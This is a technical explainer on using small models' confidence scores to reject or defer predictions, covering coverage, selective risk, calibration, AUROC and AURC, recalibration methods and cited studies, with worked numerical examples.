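# Using confidence scores from small models to reject or defer predictions

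## What rejection and deferral ask of a confidence score

A confidence score is a number attached to a model's prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. Many systems use it to decide whether to accept a small model's answer. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it either gives no answer, which is called rejection, or passes the input to a stronger model or a person, which is called deferral. A cascade is a system in which a model that costs less to run answers first and some inputs then go to one that costs more.

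Small models suit rejection and deferral because they cost little. Many of them also make a lot of mistakes and attach very high confidence to nearly every answer, right or wrong. Such scores are sometimes worthless, but the system only has to decide which answers to keep. Scores that are all far too high can still be used for this if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

Khan Academy, the online education provider, has a typical use for a cascade in marking students' explanations of their mathematics. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, simulated one on 2,100 marking decisions. A small language model reads a conversation between a student and a chatbot, judges whether the student has met one criterion of a rubric, and then writes an integer from 0 to 100 for the probability that its judgment is correct. If the integer falls below a threshold,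 a large model's judgment replaces the small model's. In one of the pairs that Burleigh tested, the large model costs roughly ten times as much per token, so keeping judgments with the small model saves money.

A number that a language model writes alongside its answer, as here, is called verbalized confidence. Other scores come from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to the option it picked. A score need not be a probability. The decision models that Yan and Guo (2026) released in *Chinese Decision* also return a "sharpness" value, which is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. Yan and Guo warn against reading that value as a chance of being correct, but a threshold still works on it.

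The reject option is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading badly printed characters as a decision problem and sought the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Chow introduced a version in 1970 that assigns a loss to each outcome. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named classification with a reject option "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between how much a classifier answers and how often it errs.

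### Coverage, selective risk and a worked example

That trade-off has two quantities in it. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system keeps the small model's own answer, and selective risk is the error rate among the kept answers. For N inputs and a threshold τ:

coverage(τ) = (number of answers with score ≥ τ) / N

selective risk(τ) = (number of wrong answers with score ≥ τ) / (number of answers with score ≥ τ)

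If no answer reaches the threshold, coverage is zero and selective risk is undefined. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. In a cascade, the curve describes only the answers accepted from the small model, so the accuracy of the whole system also depends on how accurately the stronger model answers the rest.

Suppose that a small model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 of them right. The questions differ in difficulty, and the model's scores differ a little too:

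| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% | 0.99 |
| Medium | 300 | 120 | 180 | 40% | 0.95 |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% | 0.90 |

The system decides which answers to keep using only the scores, with no information about which questions are hard. At a threshold of 0.90, it keeps every answer, and 60% are wrong. A threshold of 0.95 drops the hard questions and leaves 500 answers, 300 of them right, for 60% accuracy at 50% coverage. A threshold of 0.99 leaves only the easy questions, so a model with 40% accuracy overall can answer 20% of the questions with 90% accuracy.

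In the table, rejecting the hard questions removes 400 errors and 100 correct answers, or four errors for each correct answer lost. Rejecting the medium questions as well removes another 180 errors and 120 correct answers, a ratio of only 1.5. Whether the second step is worth taking depends on how serious an error is and what happens to the rejected questions.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real scores with a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With a perfect ordering, all the kept answers are correct until coverage equals the model's overall accuracy. Beyond that point, their accuracy is the overall accuracy divided by coverage. For the model in the table, a perfect ordering would give no errors up to 40% coverage. At 50% coverage, it would give 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for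 the actual scores and about 40% for answers kept at random. Low overall accuracy therefore limits what rejection can achieve, however good the scores are. This model can supply at most 400 correct answers.

Ranking quality is how well the scores place correct predictions above wrong ones, whatever the scores' actual values. The usual measure is the error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ordering gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. In the example, there are 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction scores higher in 152,400 of them and ties in 65,200, so the AUROC is 0.77.

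### Calibration, and a calibrated model that is no help

None of this used the fact that the model's scores look like percentages. If people are going to read them as percentages, a different property matters. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: of all the predictions with a confidence of 80%, 80% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

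P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

With a finite set of predictions nobody can check this at every value of p, so the common practice is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are right, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. For the model in the table, with each difficulty group as a bin, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.533. (The choice of bins happens not to matter here. The model is overconfident in every group, so the gaps add up to the difference between its mean confidence, 0.933, and its accuracy, 0.40, however one draws the bins.)

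An ECE of 0.533 is very bad, but small models can produce values this high. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.687 for Gemma3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on grade-school science questions.

Poor calibration harms operators who take the scores at face value. An operator who wants 90% accuracy and sets the threshold at 0.90 will keep all 1,000 answers, and only 40% of them will be correct. With labelled questions, the operator can instead count the errors at each threshold and find that 0.99 gives 90% accuracy. The operator can also recalibrate the scores by fitting a function on labelled data that converts them to better-calibrated probabilities. Here it would change 0.99 to 0.90, 0.95 to 0.40 and 0.90 to 0.20. The ECE on those data would drop to zero, but the operator would have the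 same choices of which answers to keep, because the three groups would still be in the same order.

A second model also gets 400 of the 1,000 questions right, but it outputs a confidence of 0.40 every time. Its predictions all fall in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.40, so its ECE is 0 and it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence scores are useless for rejection, because a threshold of 0.40 or lower keeps every answer and a higher one keeps none. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

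*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts) gives a version of this contrast, using an image classifier that is right half of the time. A constant confidence of 0.5 is calibrated and correctly predicts average accuracy, which might lead someone not to deploy the classifier at all. But because every image gets the same score, a threshold cannot separate likely errors from other predictions. An overconfident score that assigns 0.9 to half of the images, where accuracy is 80%, and 0.7 to the other half, where accuracy is 20%, lets the system keep the more accurate half. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) cite the same limitation of constant scores to explain why they judge confidence by the area under the risk-coverage curve and not by ECE.

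Real models come close to both patterns. In Shen's tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 33.7% of the science questions correctly. Recalibration on 200 labelled questions reduced its ECE from 0.497 to 0.022, but the AUROC was 0.522. The recalibrated scores closely match the model's average accuracy but barely help identify which answers are wrong.

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, reported a result closer to that of the model in the table. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 56% of 2,816 English medical exam questions correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.948 and an ECE of 0.386. When Mariya kept only the 20% of answers with the highest scores, the error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. Mariya ranked the answers by the margin between the model's two leading options but computed ECE from the probability of the leading option alone,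 so the comparison is slightly inexact. Both measures come from the same option probabilities, which greatly overstated the model's accuracy but still carried a good deal of information about errors.

### Size, accuracy and calibration

Small size, frequent errors and unreliable confidence scores are separate problems in a model, although they often occur together. Only some of them matter for rejection.

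Deferring to a model with more parameters and a higher price does not guarantee better answers, because on a narrow task a small model may be as accurate as a much larger one, or more accurate. In Burleigh's marking task, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the majority of human experts on 91.7% of decisions, and the large GPT-5.4 on 91.0%. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a wider gap, with 92.7% accuracy for the small model and 87.5% for Gemma 4 31B on the same input. Deferring the least confident half of the small model's answers to Gemma lowered the combined accuracy to 87.7%. These tasks are specialised, however, and on the general question sets that Shen used, accuracy rose with size in every model family.

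Large models can be badly calibrated too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on question answering and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave confidence of about 98% for answers that were right about 82% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and compared its estimated chances of success with the results. The estimates were much too high, but their AUROC was 0.714, so the model tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it later resolved. Small models can also be fairly well calibrated. Burleigh's three had ECEs between 0.042 and 0.097 without recalibration.

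Calibration does not consistently improve or worsen with model size. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that deeper and wider image classifiers were more accurate but worse calibrated. Shen found that ECE fell as language models grew. The median verbalized confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task, regardless of accuracy, so larger models looked better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards a confidence level that hardly changed. In such a comparison, ECE largely measures accuracy. But among the 15 leading models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

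High accuracy does not guarantee that a model's confidence scores rank its answers usefully. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of Shen's science questions correctly, but its verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, so a threshold on it would find errors hardly better than chance. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) reports the reverse for Ministral-3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. On medical entrance-exam questions, it was right about 19% of the time, less than half as often as GPT-4.1, but its best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.670 for GPT-4.1's best. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 ranked its answers better. Kapikiran and colleagues tried nine scoring methods, and these AUROCs come from the method that did best for each model on the test questions,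 so they are somewhat optimistic for both models.

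## Why the order of the scores matters more than their values

In the worked example, recalibration reduced the ECE of the 40%-accurate model from 0.533 to zero, but the operator still had the same sets of answers to choose from. Any strictly increasing change to a single score leaves those sets the same, however much it alters the values, because it preserves their order. Some common recalibration methods seem to make a strictly increasing change but don't, which explains much of the disagreement over whether calibration helps a system reject errors.

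### Why a strictly increasing change makes no difference

Prediction i has score c_i. We replace this score with g(c_i), where g is a strictly increasing function, meaning that g(a) < g(b) whenever a < b.

1. Any two predictions compare the same way before and after. If c_i < c_j, then g(c_i) < g(c_j), and if the old scores tie, so do the new ones.
2. Every set of answers that the system can keep using the old scores, it can also keep using the new ones. Take a threshold that keeps at least one answer, and let m be the lowest score among the kept answers. The kept answers are exactly those with c_i ≥ m. By step 1 they are also exactly those with g(c_i) ≥ g(m), so a threshold of g(m) on the new scores keeps the same set.
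3. The reverse holds too. Suppose that a threshold t on the new scores keeps some set, and let m be the lowest old score in it. Every answer in the set has c_i ≥ m. Any answer with c_i ≥ m has g(c_i) ≥ g(m) ≥ t, so it belongs to the set. A threshold of m on the old scores therefore keeps the same set. (A threshold above the highest score keeps nothing in either case.)
4. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which answers the system keeps, so the risk-coverage curve has the same points. The error-detection AUROC depends only on how pairs of predictions compare, so by step 1 it is the same as well.

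Shen proves the same result and applies it to Platt scaling, a recalibration method that fits two numbers, a slope and a constant, to the log-odds of the score. The fitted slope was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, which makes the function strictly increasing. For Gemma3-1B on the science questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.687 to 0.030. The AUROC was 0.516 before and after. (A negative slope would reverse the order and turn an AUROC of A into 1 − A.)

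The proof shows that the same choices of which answers to keep remain available, but a given threshold may no longer produce the same choice. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.90 keeps all 1,000 answers before recalibration and only the 200 easy ones afterwards, so anyone who changes the score has to reset the threshold too.

### Temperature scaling with three or more classes

Many classifiers compute a raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax, with T chosen on labelled data. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The predicted class for each input stays the same, but the order of the inputs by confidence can change when there are more than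 two classes.

With two classes it does. With more, it may not, as the formula for the top probability shows:

confidence at temperature T = 1 / (1 + Σ r_j^(1/T))

The sum runs over every class except the top one, and r_j is the original probability of class j divided by that of the top class. With two classes there is only one ratio, and the input with the smaller ratio has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more, the whole set of ratios matters. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, give a toy case with three images and four classes:

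| Image | Class probabilities, highest first | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 0.3 | At T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.38, 0.30, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.299 |

Changing the temperature can reverse the order of two images' confidence scores. Suppose a model gives image A class probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The confidence is the highest probability, so A ranks above B. At a temperature of 0.3, the ratio of each other probability to the highest one is raised to the power 3.33. The ratio for A's closest competitor falls only from 0.889 to 0.675, while the ratio for each of B's three competitors falls from 0.5 to 0.099. The ratios now add up to 0.683 for A and 0.298 for B, so the confidences become 1/1.683 = 0.594 and 1/1.298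 = 0.771. A system that accepted only the image with the higher confidence would now accept B instead of A.

At very low temperatures, the order of the scores generally depends on the gap between the top two logits. At very high temperatures, it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits. Changing the temperature can therefore reorder the scores as well as rescale them, because it changes how much the weaker classes count.

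Temperature scaling can reorder inputs, and how many pairs it reorders depends on the model and on how far the fitted temperature is from 1. Rabanser and Papernot accept that reordering can happen but argue that it affects only a tiny fraction of inputs, since two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because two inputs can stay in their new order after they change places. Images A and B, for example, change places at a temperature of about 0.585 and stay in the new order at every lower temperature.

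Shen uses "temperature scaling" for a different operation, dividing the log-odds of a single verbalized number by T. This operation is strictly increasing for every positive T, so the proof applies to it.

### Ties, classes and groups

Isotonic regression, another common recalibration method, fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the scores to observed correctness, so all the scores on a step become equal. In Shen's tests it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, which replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, because it destroys the order within each bin. They are right, and the same objection applies to isotonic regression wherever a step covers more than one score. This contradicts an earlier passage in their paper, where they list both methods among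 those that leave the sets of kept predictions identical.

Suppose that in a small labelled sample from the worked example, the medium questions are answered no more accurately than the hard ones. Isotonic regression then gives both groups the same value. The AUROC on the full 1,000 questions falls from 0.77 to 0.71, and no threshold gives 50% coverage any more. If the system reaches 50% by picking at random among the tied answers, 52.5% of the answers it accepts are correct instead of 60%. Merging can never lower the AUROC on the labelled data used for the fit, because it happens only where higher scores did not bring higher accuracy. It lowers the AUROC on new data when that pattern was due to chance. The system can easily avoid this loss by reporting the isotonic value but applying its threshold to the raw score.

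Platt scaling preserves the order of a binary classifier's "yes" probabilities but can change the order of its confidence scores. Confidence here is usually the probability of the chosen answer, so a classifier that gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 answers "no" with a confidence of 0.9. Suppose two inputs have "yes" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, and therefore confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. Adding 1 to the log-odds of "yes" changes the probabilities to 0.23 and 0.92 and the confidences to 0.77 and 0.92, which reverses their order. The added constant raises confidence in every "yes" and lowers it in every confident "no", so it is in effect a separate correction for each predicted class.

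Separate corrections can be very useful when a model's scores have different offsets in different groups. Suppose that a model answers 200 history questions and 200 chemistry questions, and gives its history answers higher scores although it gets fewer of them right:

| Subject | Raw score | Right out of 100 | Score after recalibration by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.95 | 60 | 0.60 |
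| History | 0.85 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Chemistry | 0.80 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Chemistry | 0.70 | 50 | 0.50 |

Within each subject, higher scores go with higher accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.71 for history and 0.74 for chemistry. When the subjects are pooled, the AUROC is 0.45, slightly worse than chance. A threshold that keeps half of the answers keeps all the history ones, of which 40% are right, compared with 55% of all answers. Recalibrating each subject separately keeps the order within each subject but moves the better chemistry answers to the top of the pool. The AUROC rises to 0.78, and 75% of the answers in the top half are now right. Applying a single increasing function to all the raw scores could not achieve this, because it would leave the order of the pool unchanged.

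Such a correction needs groups that the system can identify when it answers, such as the subject or the predicted class. It can't use the true class, which the system doesn't know. It also needs enough labelled data in each group. With 50 labelled answers per group and accuracy around 55%, each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 10 points. If the groups really have the same offset, correcting for a difference of that size only adds noise to the ranking of the pooled answers. Rabanser and Papernot cite work by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust each class separately, consistently lowered the AUROC.

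### An experiment that separates values from order

Kubaty and colleagues tested the two kinds of change on early-exit networks, which have extra classifiers attached to their intermediate layers. Computation stops at the first classifier whose confidence reaches its threshold, so a single network works as a cascade and uses less computation on easy inputs.

The network was MSDNet, an image classifier with seven blocks of layers. Kubaty and colleagues trained it three times from different starting points and averaged the results. They held back 2.5% of the training images and used them to calibrate each exit by temperature scaling. Then they deliberately made the calibration worse in two ways.

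For the order-preserving version, they put each confidence c through the function

new confidence = 1/C + (1 − 1/C) × ((c − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C))^α

where C is the number of classes. An α of 10 made the network badly underconfident and an α of 0.1 made it badly overconfident. The ECE became much worse in both cases, but the curves of accuracy against computing cost were almost identical to those of the calibrated network.

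With 100 classes and an α of 10, confidences of 0.04 and 0.05 both end up so close to 0.01 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to the same value. Kubaty and colleagues therefore mixed in 5% of the original confidence to keep such scores distinct. Rounding scores for storage or display can create ties in the same way.

The other version multiplied each exit's fitted temperature by 3 or by 0.3, and this time the curves moved. The overconfident network, with the lower temperatures, reached a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than the calibrated one, despite its much higher ECE. The overconfident version also did slightly better in further tests on networks calibrated with two other procedures.

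In all these comparisons, each network had its own thresholds, chosen on validation data so that a set share of images left at each exit. That is why changes that kept the scores in the same order had so little effect. If every network had used the same fixed thresholds, the underconfident one would have sent many more images to the later layers.

Kubaty and colleagues propose replacing ECE with a version of the error-detection AUROC for such networks. It counts stopping as correct if the current exit is right, or if every later exit would also be wrong, since further computation could not help. This measure was the same for all three networks in the order-preserving experiment and highest for the overconfident network in the other experiment. The experiments do not show that overconfidence itself helps, since the order-preserving version with an α of 0.1 was also overconfident and did not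 improve.

### How far a score is from the best possible order

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap as the accuracy that a perfect ordering would give at a given coverage, minus the actual accuracy of the kept answers. In the example with three difficulty levels, the gap at 50% coverage is 80% − 60%, or 20 percentage points.

A gap can arise because the scores are in a poor order, or because nobody could have predicted which answers would be right. Let q(x) be the probability that the model's answer to input x is correct, given the available information about x. Then the gap splits exactly into two parts:

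gap(c) = [perfect accuracy at c − mean q over the best share c] + [mean q over the best share c − mean q over the kept share c]

The "best share" is the fraction c of inputs with the highest q. The first bracket measures how unpredictable correctness is, and it stays the same regardless of how good the score is. The second, which Rabanser and Papernot call ranking regret, is the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong inputs. Both are nonnegative, and neither contains the scores' numerical values, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves both unchanged.

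For the history and chemistry questions, a perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy at 50% coverage. If subject and raw score are the only useful information, the best available ordering gives 75%, and the raw scores give 40%. The raw scores therefore fall 60 points short of perfect, with 25 points due to unpredictability and 35 to ranking regret. Recalibrating by subject removes the ranking regret, but removing the other 25 points would require more information.

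What counts as available information is partly a choice. If every question has one settled answer and the model always responds to it the same way, then q is either 0 or 1 for each exact question. The whole gap is then ranking regret, but only in the sense that someone who already knew the answers could remove it.

Rabanser and Papernot go on to break the gap down further. Their theorem for two classes says that it is never larger than the sum of three terms: noise in the labels, a measure of how far the classifier is from the best possible one, and ranking regret. As printed, the theorem is wrong. Suppose that the true class is 1 with probability 0.4 for every input, and that the classifier always predicts 1. Its accuracy is 0.4. At 40% coverage a perfect ordering would give an accuracy of 1, so the gap is 0.6. The terms on the other side are:

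- label noise, or the error rate of the best possible classifier: 0.4
- classifier error, defined as the average difference between q and the probability of class 1: |0.4 − 0.4| = 0
- ranking regret: 0, because all the inputs are alike

The terms add up to only 0.4 because the second one is zero whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even if class 0 is more likely. If the second term instead measured how much less accurate the classifier is than the best possible one, it would be 0.2 here and the total would be 0.6. But the first two terms would then always add up to the selective risk, which can never be smaller than the gap, so the inequality would give very little information. The exact split is still sound because it does not depend on the theorem.

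Their experiments do not depend on it either. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, which can reorder inputs much more freely, reduced the gap the most.

### The dispute over whether calibration helps

Published results on calibration and error detection seem to conflict. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for detecting errors. Most of the methods they tested act during training. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct class, and mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels.

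On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an ordinary ResNet110 network had an error-detection AUROC of 0.908. Mixup lowered the AUROC to 0.869, even though it reduced the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, and label smoothing lowered the AUROC to 0.819. Zhu and colleagues found that these methods made the network less confident in its correct answers, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. The damage varied a lot between methods. Focal loss, which puts more weight on difficult examples, cut the ECE to 0.016 and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), which extends these experiments, reports similar harm from several methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data.

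The invariance proof does not apply to such methods, because they produce a different network with different answers. The new network may be more useful even if it ranks its answers slightly worse. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, mixup lowered the AUROC from 0.865 to 0.863, but it also lowered the average selective risk over all coverages from 0.067 to 0.065, because the network made fewer errors overall.

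The disagreement is narrower for temperature scaling, which doesn't change the network's answers. Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on validation data made error detection slightly worse. Even a temperature chosen on the test images to give the best error detection barely improved it. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, and found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC. The models that improved were mainly those with a fitted temperature below 1, while those with one above 1 tended to get worse.

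That may explain most of the conflict. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, and networks like those in Zhu's tests are usually overconfident. The better trade-off in the early-exit experiments also came from lower temperatures. These results all come from image classifiers with many classes, so a language model choosing among four options may behave differently. But comparing the AUROC before and after scaling takes little computation, and if scaling lowers it, the system can keep using the raw score for its threshold.

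Better-calibrated models do not always rank their answers better. Across the classifiers that Galil and colleagues studied, lower ECE went with higher AUROC, but only moderately, with a rank correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiT models, where the better-calibrated models tended to rank their answers worse.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. Rejecting the most uncertain predictions often made the results worse. This happened most for conditions where calibration error was high among the patients who had them, usually a minority. The pattern held for three model designs and seems at first to support the case for calibration.

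For the cases the model kept, Lechuga López and colleagues measured how well it separated patients with a condition from those without it, rather than its error rate. That separation can get worse when rejection leaves very few patients with the condition, even if the kept predictions contain fewer errors.

The study's measure of calibration is also hard to interpret, because it includes only patients who have the condition. If 10% of patients have it and a model gives every patient a probability of 0.1, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its error by this measure is 0.9. The study's main model, MedFuse, had a similar result for one group of respiratory diseases, with an ECE of 0.007 overall and 0.92 among the patients affected. A high value may therefore mean that the model can barely recognise the condition, which would harm selective prediction however well calibrated the model was.

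The attempted fixes fit the distinction between values and order better. Temperature scaling slightly improved MedFuse's overall ECE but left its average score for separating the kept patients at 0.705. Retraining with more weight on patients who had the rarer conditions raised that score to 0.764, even though the overall ECE worsened from 0.021 to 0.049. The gains were uneven and rarely statistically significant for individual conditions. When the model kept all patients, retraining raised its AUROC only from 0.739 to 0.742. Much like the constant added to the log-odds of "yes", the extra weight probably raised the predicted probabilities of rare conditions and so changed which predictions counted as confident enough to keep.

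## Measuring whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones

The worked example began with known counts of right and wrong answers at each score. For a real model, the operator has to find these counts from labelled examples:

1. Draw examples at random from the inputs that the system will handle, and run the model on them with the prompt and settings it will have in use.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
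3. Sort the answers by score and count how many different values there are.
4. Draw the risk-coverage curve, with one point for a threshold at each value.
5. Calculate one or more summary figures, with an interval for each.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark right or wrong, but free text needs a rule for what counts as correct. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise scientific papers in one sentence. They separated correct summaries from incorrect ones with a cutoff of 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. A different cutoff would change which summaries count as errors, and so could change all the figures below.

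The most confident errors are worth checking by hand, because some may be labelling mistakes. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) did this for two scoring methods on CIFAR-10 in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* and found that the misclassified images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

### How many different scores there are

Verbalized confidence tends to cluster on a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but each used only 15 to 28 different values. For every model, the three most common values covered more than 78% of the answers.

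When a model uses only a few confidence values, there are few thresholds to choose from. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Rejecting 23.6% of its answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the remaining answers. An operator who wanted 98% would have had to reject 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

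Scores from small models can be more concentrated. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 87% to 97% of answers were at the top of the confidence scale, so the AUROC depended on the few remaining answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives 95 answers the top score, and the other five answers are all wrong. The AUROC is only 0.56, yet the operator can reject those five errors without losing a correct answer. The operator can't use the score to pick out the other 35 errors, because they have the same score as the correct answers.

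### AUROC

The pair counts behind the worked example's AUROC come from one row of arithmetic for each group of right answers:

| Right answers | Wrong answers with a lower score | Wrong answers with the same score | Pairs in the right order | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 easy | 580 | 20 | 104,400 | 3,600 |
| 120 medium | 400 | 180 | 48,000 | 21,600 |
| 100 hard | 0 | 400 | 0 | 40,000 |
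| Total | | | 152,400 | 65,200 |

AUROC = (152,400 + ½ × 65,200) / 240,000 = 0.771

Counting each tie as half gives the same result, on average, as putting tied answers in random order.

AUROC does not depend on how many answers are right, and it can rise when the model gets worse. Suppose the model in the example now gets wrong the 100 hard questions it had answered correctly, so its accuracy falls from 40% to 30%. The new errors all have the lowest score, which makes them easy to detect, and the AUROC rises from 0.771 to 0.929. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) warns about this effect in comparisons of scoring methods that also change the classifier.

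Confidence scores can also have a high AUROC when most of the model's answers are wrong. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on diagnosing very rare diseases. One model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, but only 4.3% of its diagnoses were right. Even if its confidence had ranked every right diagnosis above every wrong one, keeping only the top 10% would have given at most 43% accuracy.

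The other weakness of AUROC is that it combines all possible thresholds, when the operator will use only one. For example, a second score for the same 1,000 answers might have only two values, with 340 right and 160 wrong answers at the higher value and 60 right and 440 wrong answers at the lower. Its AUROC is 0.792, slightly higher than the original score's 0.771. At 50% coverage its accuracy is also higher, at 68% compared with 60%. But at 20% coverage the system has to pick 200 of the top 500 answers at random, so accuracy stays at about 68%, compared with 90% for the original score.

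### AURC and E-AURC

AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all coverages. Lower is better. With tied answers in random order, AURC is 0.370 for the original score and 0.406 for the two-value score, so the original score is better by AURC but worse by AUROC.

AURC gives a lot of weight to confident errors. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong and the next few are right, selective risk is 100% when the system keeps one answer, 50% when it keeps two and 33% when it keeps three. That one error raises the curve at every coverage, most of all at low coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight of an error as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with the same score or a lower one. This weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle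 of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile. Among 1,000 predictions with different scores, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle.

A few labels can therefore determine the result of a comparison. In the CIFAR-10 test by Traub and colleagues, one of the two methods had higher accuracy and better ranking quality but a worse AURC, because of a few confident errors out of 446. These errors were on the ambiguous or wrongly labelled images.

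Whether this weighting is a fault depends on the use. When a system keeps only its most confident answers, errors among those answers matter, so *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) sticks to AURC-based figures.

AURC also depends heavily on accuracy. For a model with accuracy a, a perfect ordering has an AURC of (1 − a) + a ln a, which is 0.233 when a is 0.4. E-AURC, or excess AURC, subtracts this value to isolate ranking quality, leaving 0.136 for the original score. The subtraction removes only part of the dependence on accuracy. A useless score has an AURC equal to the model's error rate, so its E-AURC is −a ln a, which is 0.367 for a model with 40% accuracy but only 0.095 for one with 90% accuracy. Useless scores from the more accurate model would therefore have a lower, and therefore better, E-AURC than the informative scores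 in the example.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) divides E-AURC by its value for a score no better than chance. This puts models of different accuracy on the same scale, where 0 means perfect separation and 1 means chance. The example gets 0.37. The measure still gives extra weight to confident errors.

### Ties and other details that change AURC

When many answers share a score, AURC depends on how the evaluator fills in the curve between thresholds. The original score has only three values, and its AURC can come out in three ways:

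| Treatment of coverages between thresholds | AURC |
|---|---|
| Straight lines between the points, starting from zero risk at zero coverage | 0.335 |
| Tied answers in random order | 0.370 |
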